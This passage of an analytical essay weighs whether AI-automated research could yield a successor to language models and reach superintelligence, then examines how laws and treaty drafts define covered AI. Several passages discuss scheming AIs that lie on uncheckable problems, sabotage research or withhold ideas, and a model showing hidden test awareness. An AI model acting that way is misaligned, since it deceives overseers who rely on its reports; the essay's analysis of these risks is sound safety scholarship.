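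To decide whether such an ASI confirms a thesis about *current* techniques, it helps to ask what would have happened if people had discovered the new method themselves. If their ASI would also have killed everyone, the new method is the cause, and the thesis about current techniques isn't confirmed. Similarly, a meltdown at a nuclear reactor designed with slide rules doesn't confirm a thesis about slide rules. If people would have worked more slowly and understood more before switching anything on, the decision to use AI researchers made the difference, and it is more reasonable to say that the thesis is confirmed.

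### No, because techniques and understanding both improve

Somebody could answer no just because the techniques were new. A more interesting reason is that AI systems doing the research could improve people's understanding as well as the techniques, so that neither condition of the thesis still holds when an ASI arrives.

Peter McCluskey, the reviewer who compared AI safety to raising an army that won't stage a coup, thinks almost superhuman AIs will probably help people build ASI. He is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and that they mostly lack a good way to tell which ones work. He would therefore build AIs that are far better than people at weighing large amounts of evidence but no better at anything else, and ask them to predict the results of different research strategies.

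Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish prediction from steering, which is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome. McCluskey relies on this distinction, and thinks an AI can get much better at predicting without coming to want anything else. That may be true, but companies in 2026 use AI systems that do research to write code and run experiments, which takes steering as well as prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject two versions of the plan to have AIs do alignment research. In the weak version, AIs only help people work out what is going on inside other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fairly unintelligent AI could help with this. But they think that being able to read part of an AI's mind doesn't give people a plan for aligning it, just as knowing what happens inside atoms doesn't give them a plan for a reactor that won't melt down.

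In the strong version, AIs do all the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody can trust such an AI before solving the alignment problem. They also argue that any AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive, and that researchers would be very unlikely to tell its honest solutions from traps. McCluskey thinks they dismiss the idea too quickly, because there are many possible AIs and many ways to find out what each can be trusted to do, just as people trust one another in some situations and not in others.

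Carlsmith proposes a target between the two versions, which is AIs that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts while people still check the work. Building such AIs is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. MacAskill was also counting on help from AIs near the human level when he asked how anyone could be sure that alignment work would not be enough.

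Carlsmith describes several ways the plan could fail. One is that people might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. Some AI research is easy to judge because its results can be scored, and some resembles ordinary biology or physics, where experiments can test theories. But part of alignment research is closer to philosophy, where people can only think hard about the arguments and have often failed to agree. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating the experimental part first and using a huge amount of it to find better ways to check the rest.

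One such experiment would train an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, people have some reason to trust its answers at difficulty 3, which they can't grade. This doesn't work if the AI is scheming, since it could answer honestly at difficulty 2 and start lying at difficulty 3. A scheming AI might also sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

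Carlsmith compares the problem to a detective judging an alibi. The detective believes Bob partly because his story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem clever enough to have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail would prove nothing. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about traps, but Carlsmith only needs help from AIs about as good as top human researchers, so the traps should be easier to find. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on whether the traps would be easy enough to find.

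The plan could also fail because companies don't give it enough time or computing power. Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for research driven by AIs. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that the company calls this an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time but much less computing power than training a new model.

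Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. An AI can't fake a high score on a hard mathematics test, but it can behave well just because it has noticed that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model, probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Carlsmith adds that mistakes in alignment research can do more harm. A company can try again if a bad idea ruins a training run, but it might not be able to if it trusts a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

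Even if AIs were equally good at alignment and capabilities research, that wouldn't be enough to solve alignment before ASI arrives. Suppose that without their help, ASI is five years away and a solution to alignment is ten. If AIs make all research four times as fast, ASI arrives in 15 months and the solution in 30. For the solution to come first, alignment research has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research, or people have to hold capabilities back.

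McCluskey is therefore mainly predicting that events will differ from the example, rather than judging the example itself. In the example everyone died, so the builders' understanding evidently hadn't improved enough to save them. It may still have improved a good deal, in which case the thesis about present understanding didn't strictly come true, even though everyone died.

### Good enough to find a replacement

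A third answer is that it hardly matters which method produces the dangerous system. If language models can find the method that replaces them, the claim that language models will never be superintelligent is not reassuring, even if it is true.

A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts argued that scaling might produce a system that was clunky and unsuitable for many purposes but "still barely sufficient" to develop a better architecture within another year or two. The commenter knew of no argument that could confidently rule this out. Such a system might learn very wastefully, for example by generating large sets of problems and solutions and retraining on them whenever it encountered a new subject. It could still do enough research to find an algorithm suitable for an ASI, even if its own was quite unsuitable.

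Another forum commenter drew some comfort from the same idea. This commenter thought the success of language models was the only reason to expect AGI very soon, particularly because the models might invent something more efficient and more dangerous. To do that, they would presumably have to become better than human researchers first. If they stopped improving before then, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, and called this "a big sigh of relief".

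Someone replied that the relief should be only partial. They said that training a system with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would probably cost about $30,000 within five years. Human researchers could therefore afford many experiments at that scale even if language models were no help. They estimated about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress stalled.

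The two commenters agree more than they seem to, because both think the important threshold is the ability to do original AI research, which is lower than superintelligence. In an invented example, a sceptic gives language models a 10% chance of becoming superintelligent and a 30% chance of falling short but inventing a different system that does. That adds up to a 40% chance that language models lead to superintelligence, even though the sceptic is 90% sure that they won't become superintelligent themselves.

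Byrnes can reject the 30% because he doubts that language models will invent the new method. Someone who doubts only that language models will become superintelligent needs a separate reason to reject it. The argument also concerns only the arrival of ASI. If the research that led to the new method also showed how to choose an AI's goals, the successor might be safer than a scaled-up language model.

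### When research speeds itself up

How quickly a replacement could follow depends partly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which a fixed set of computers runs one AI that can do everything a human AI researcher can. The AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two copies. Those two copies write the papers for the next doubling, and so on.

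Later doublings need more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first. What matters is how many more:

| Doubling | AIs at work | Months, if each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | Months, if each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The number of AIs doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles. In the last column, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that the model reaches infinite progress after eight months. Real progress can't be infinite, so physical limits would have to slow it at some point.

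Forethought measures this with a number $r$, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs are available to do it. The time it takes is multiplied by

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

Progress speeds up if $r$ is more than 1 and slows down if it is less. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated $r$ from the history of several fields. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best use of limited resources. At 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before. But the plausible range for image recognition ran from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

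These estimates are based mostly on refinements to existing kinds of program. A completely new method would start with its own supply of easy improvements, which might be large. But Forethought also cites a study of many families of algorithms over several decades, in which nearly half the families barely became more efficient at solving very large problems.

The simple model also leaves out two obstacles. AIs need computers for their experiments as well as for their thinking, and training a new model can take months. If each generation took three months to train, there could be only four a year, however fast the AIs thought. Forethought replies that better algorithms would make both experiments and training runs shorter, so these obstacles would slow the process but not necessarily stop it.

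MacAskill expects massive acceleration and calls it the key challenge, but he doesn't expect the most extreme kind of explosion. His best guess is that the first year after AI fully automates AI research would bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He puts the chance of a much larger jump at 10% to 20%. His best guess doesn't require $r$ to be above 1. If software's first doubling took a month and $r$ were 0.7, five doublings would take about 300 days by Forethought's figures. They would take two and a half years at the rate Forethought estimated for human researchers, which is one doubling every six months.

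Even this slower course would make a new method more likely to arrive soon. By Alexander's rule of thumb, the nine-year-old transformer has a 10% chance of getting an equally important successor in an ordinary year. The chance would rise to 25% if one year contained three years of progress, and to 36% if it contained five. This assumes that AIs speed up the search for new methods as much as the refinement of old ones. They may not, since refinements are usually easier to score.

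Most experts at the 2025 workshop expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because the two groups start from different views of how AI research works. Someone who thinks research is mostly engineering will see faster coding as the start of an explosion in AI progress, while someone who thinks research depends on rare good ideas will see it as a better tool.

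### What AI researchers had done by November 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed measurement of AI's role in AI research in September 2026. It rated AI's part in each task on a five-level scale: none, assisting, collaborating under close direction, leading from a high-level request while a person supervises, or working entirely alone. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

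Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each task was. Having an AI rate its own work is an obvious weakness. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how original the work is, so it could reach 100% even if every task were a small refinement of the transformer. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at the highest level would identify a problem, decide what needed doing and do it. Finding a new paradigm without human direction would presumably require that level, and Anthropic's figure for that level is zero.

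Claude still depended heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents working for Anthropic's staff spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, they could do at most five times as much in the same sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck when Claude began writing most of the code. If coding took 60% of a project and then became instant, the project would be only two and a half times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before. Forethought's model doesn't include people, so it doesn't describe Anthropic yet.

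OpenAI's main claim is about smaller tasks. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Under OpenAI's definition, people still set the research priorities, so a system could meet it without ever proposing a new method. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

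The best evidence that AIs can find new techniques comes from alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap between the two models in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's report. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as long in total.

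The agents designed all the experiments rather than just refining someone else's technique. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents were working to raise a score, which is the kind of research Carlsmith considers easiest to automate. The findings also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment somewhat supports Carlsmith's hope of automating experimental alignment research, but it doesn't test whether AIs can decide which problems are worth solving.

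The most independent evidence is a study METR published on 5 November 2026 of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to training information, the results of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used the company's own index of test scores and found progress 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI used in research, though very uncertainly, and judged that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up.

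If 80% of that speed-up is due to AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was a year or so earlier. That roughly matches what Anthropic had said in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The comparisons differ slightly, because AI was already giving some help in METR's earlier period. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR had warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people are bad at estimating this, and a speed-up in someone's daily work needn't speed up the whole company by as much.

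METR listed several reasons to doubt its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also found that researchers were using Claude mostly as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could speed up further by default.

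By late 2026, AIs had greatly sped up the improvement of existing methods, but there was no public evidence that they had found a new paradigm. That absence would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see what the companies were doing. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR thought best supported its conclusions, and McCandlish explained that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. A company whose AIs had found a replacement for the transformer would have an even stronger reason not to disclose it. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

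## 2023 to 2026: how laws and treaty proposals draw the line

Any law or treaty that restricts dangerous AI has to define what it covers, and every definition involves a guess about where the danger comes from. A limit on the size of training runs makes sense if the danger comes from bigger runs. A ban on superintelligence doesn't assume that, but an inspector can't tell whether a half-trained network will be superintelligent.

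An example shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose the best language model of 2026 took $5\times10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train (an assumed figure, since companies rarely publish them). A small company then finds a method that produces an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, or $5\times10^{24}$ operations. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms, about threefold a year, a reduction that large would take a little over four years. If the company can afford a full-sized training run with its new method, it might produce a model far more capable than any existing one.

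### Limits on computing power

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on every AI laboratory to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly.

The letter doesn't define "powerful". The small company would have to stop if the word refers to capability, since its model is much better than GPT-4, but could carry on if it refers to size, because GPT-4 took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The signatories seem mostly to have had size in mind. They wanted to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and said they weren't asking for a pause on AI development in general. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on computing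 power.

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its maker must then test it, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. About 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025. The small company's model took only half as many operations, but a model below the threshold can still qualify, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This model meets that definition, so the Act covers it, provided that the company or the European Commission recognises how capable it is.

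The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. David Silver's planned learner, which would train without human text, might not meet that description however capable it became. The guidelines are only indicative, so the Commission could still classify it as general-purpose.

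California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a higher threshold and no such alternative test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. The small company's model is below the threshold by a factor of 20, and the definition doesn't let regulators add a model on the basis of its capabilities alone. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but the company would already have its model by the time legislators lowered the threshold.

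### A ban on the result

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 70,000 people have signed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

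The statement doesn't mention any method, so it applies to a brain-like algorithm on a gaming computer as much as to a scaled-up language model. It doesn't apply to the small company's model, which is only as good as today's best. If the company used its method to build a superintelligence, the ban would apply, but it might be hard to tell in advance that the company was doing this.

The same problem arises in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team. The team would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their working definition of ASI is an AI so superhuman that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which would be dangerous to test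 by experiment. Under the treaty, anyone who trains an AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits is therefore legally presumed to be trying to build ASI. In practice, the ban on ASI depends on limits on computing power.

### A ban on the research

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publishing more efficient AI algorithms. They argue in *Why a research ban?* that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be much more intrusive and would fail sooner. They think better algorithms are just as deadly as better hardware. Their ban would make it a crime for the small company to publish its method, even if the company never trained a model.

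The draft treaty combines all of these approaches. The United States and China would sign first and then bring in other countries. Each would promise not to develop ASI "by any means" and to enforce these limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft repeats:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations, or use more than $10^{23}$ to train an existing model further.
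- Inspectors must approve and monitor any run of more than $10^{22}$ operations.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

The small company's run is five times the size of the largest the treaty would allow. The company couldn't evade the limit by using a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring, because 16 H100s would need about ten years at full speed to finish the run. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after another six years an equally capable model would take fewer than $10^{22}$ operations to train, and the company could then train it without telling anyone.

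This is why Scher and colleagues also restrict research. Their draft covers new training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems", like the one the company found. It also covers research outside machine learning that seems likely to lead to ASI, such as brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and the hand-written symbolic programs of earlier decades. Scher and colleagues worry that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to invent something that didn't technically count as machine learning.

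The treaty therefore covers more than the 2025 book's thesis or any of the four readings of "current paradigm", since even the grown-not-designed reading leaves out programs that people write by hand. The book's condition about understanding becomes a possible way to end the ban, as governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems. But the treaty almost reverses the condition about techniques, because it would let people go on using familiar techniques on a small scale while restricting new ones. Any run above $10^{22}$ operations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research.

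### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted the full text in *Import AI 467*. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

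"Automated AI development" refers to an activity, whatever method it produces. The term would cover a replacement for the transformer invented by AI systems, but perhaps not one invented by a person. Whether it covers the small company's model therefore depends on who found the method, which may be unclear when people and AIs do most of the research together, as at Anthropic.

Fortune called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". The signatories say that society may need time to "address emerging risks". In a complaint that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares thought this phrase could mean either agents that break out of today's test environments or future AIs that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

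A government that wanted to act on the letter would need a more precise rule. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally. This would again define the limit by results. The small company could release its model, which only equals the best existing one, but couldn't use the new method to build a better one.

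| Rule | What it covers | The small company's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Covered if this means capability, but not if it means size |
| EU AI Act | Models above $10^{25}$ operations, or as capable as the most advanced | Covered, once somebody recognises how good it is |
| California's SB 53 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations | Not covered |
| Superintelligence statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans | Not covered |
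| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Publishing better algorithms | The method is covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and research towards ASI | Both the model and the method are covered |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI development | Depends on who found the method |

### Could a cap on training runs do harm?

Byrnes considered this a month after the pause letter, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He thought pausing the largest training runs was probably good if transformative AI required only something close to today's language models, and maybe good if it required a more heavily modified language model. If it would come from anywhere else, he thought the pause was "probably counterproductive".

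He reasoned that companies can make progress through bigger training runs or better algorithms, and will do more of one if they can't do the other. Someone who thinks only a new algorithm is missing should therefore expect a cap on large training runs to bring the danger closer.

A cap on large training runs could speed up or slow down the search for new algorithms, depending on how many researchers switch to that search and how many leave the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 AI researchers are looking for new algorithms, and that the missing algorithm takes 4,000 person-years to find. They will find it in ten years. If a cap moves another 400 researchers into the search, they will find it in five. But a cap would also make AI less profitable. If funding fell so far that only 300 researchers were left, the search would take more than 13 years even if all of them worked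 on it.

One reply to Byrnes is that most of the risk visible today comes from large training runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on OpenAI's large language models, and Scher and colleagues say that recent advances have come mainly from more computing power. Capping language models would also delay any replacement they might discover, although Byrnes doubts they will discover one.

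Another reply is that slowing the field would give people more time under any reading of "current paradigm". Byrnes agrees that later is better than sooner whether or not language models fall short, so he disputes only whether a cap on large training runs would slow the field. A strict cap might also slow algorithm research, because testing new algorithms takes computing power. The treaty's limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities would hinder many such experiments.

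The treaty probably wouldn't restrict the experiments that worry Byrnes most. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish the results online. He thinks their method might need only a single gaming chip, which is far below the treaty's hardware limit, and a training run that small probably wouldn't need approval. Once the method is known, he thinks tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train an ASI. Knowing what code every giant data centre was running would then make governments only slightly safer.

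Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They expect rival paradigms to need far less computing power and say the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They also report a concern that the plan relies too heavily on AI staying in its current paradigm. They see early signs of change in OpenAI's reasoning models.

So Byrnes's objection is strong against a cap alone, like the one the 2023 letter proposed, and weaker against a treaty that also restricts algorithm research. But he doesn't think governments will restrict that research. He calls regulating work on toy models "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also expects regulators to be fooled, because researchers looking for a replacement for language models often describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". He would rather persuade researchers to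 keep dangerous ideas to themselves and managers to stop rewarding publication, though he admits that this won't gain much time.

### Enforcing a ban on ideas

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they argue that a ban on publishing would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. They compare those who carried on to people trying to enrich uranium in a garage.

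They don't give any evidence for the 99.9%. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. If there were 20,000 and 99.9% complied, about 20 would ignore the ban. On Byrnes's highest estimate, it takes 30 person-years to get from a new method's first impressive result to superintelligence, and 20 people could do that in a year and a half. They would have to find one another first, and somebody would have to discover the method without funding or open conferences. A ban would probably delay such a discovery a good deal, but it wouldn't be certain to prevent it.

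The ban would be harder to enforce than controls on uranium enrichment, because a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and special equipment, while someone could do banned research with an idea and a gaming computer. To catch such people, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They also note that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference even agreed voluntarily not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.

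Governments have restricted ideas before. A 1946 US law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen thought of it. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show such measures are possible but don't show that they will work. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a single misaligned ASI would be enough to cause disaster.

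Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating powers that governments could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these harms, and they exempt specialised uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. To the concern about abuse of power, they reply that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The 10% argument is reasonable only if the agreement would remove much of that risk, which depends on whether governments could enforce it.

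Some of these burdens come from trying to cover every method. Scher and colleagues define AI so broadly that they worry the definition might include spellcheckers. They also leave room to restrict research outside machine learning if it starts to seem likely to lead to ASI, so someone would have to monitor those fields. Someone confident that only very large training runs are dangerous could leave all of that out and regulate a few dozen data centres.
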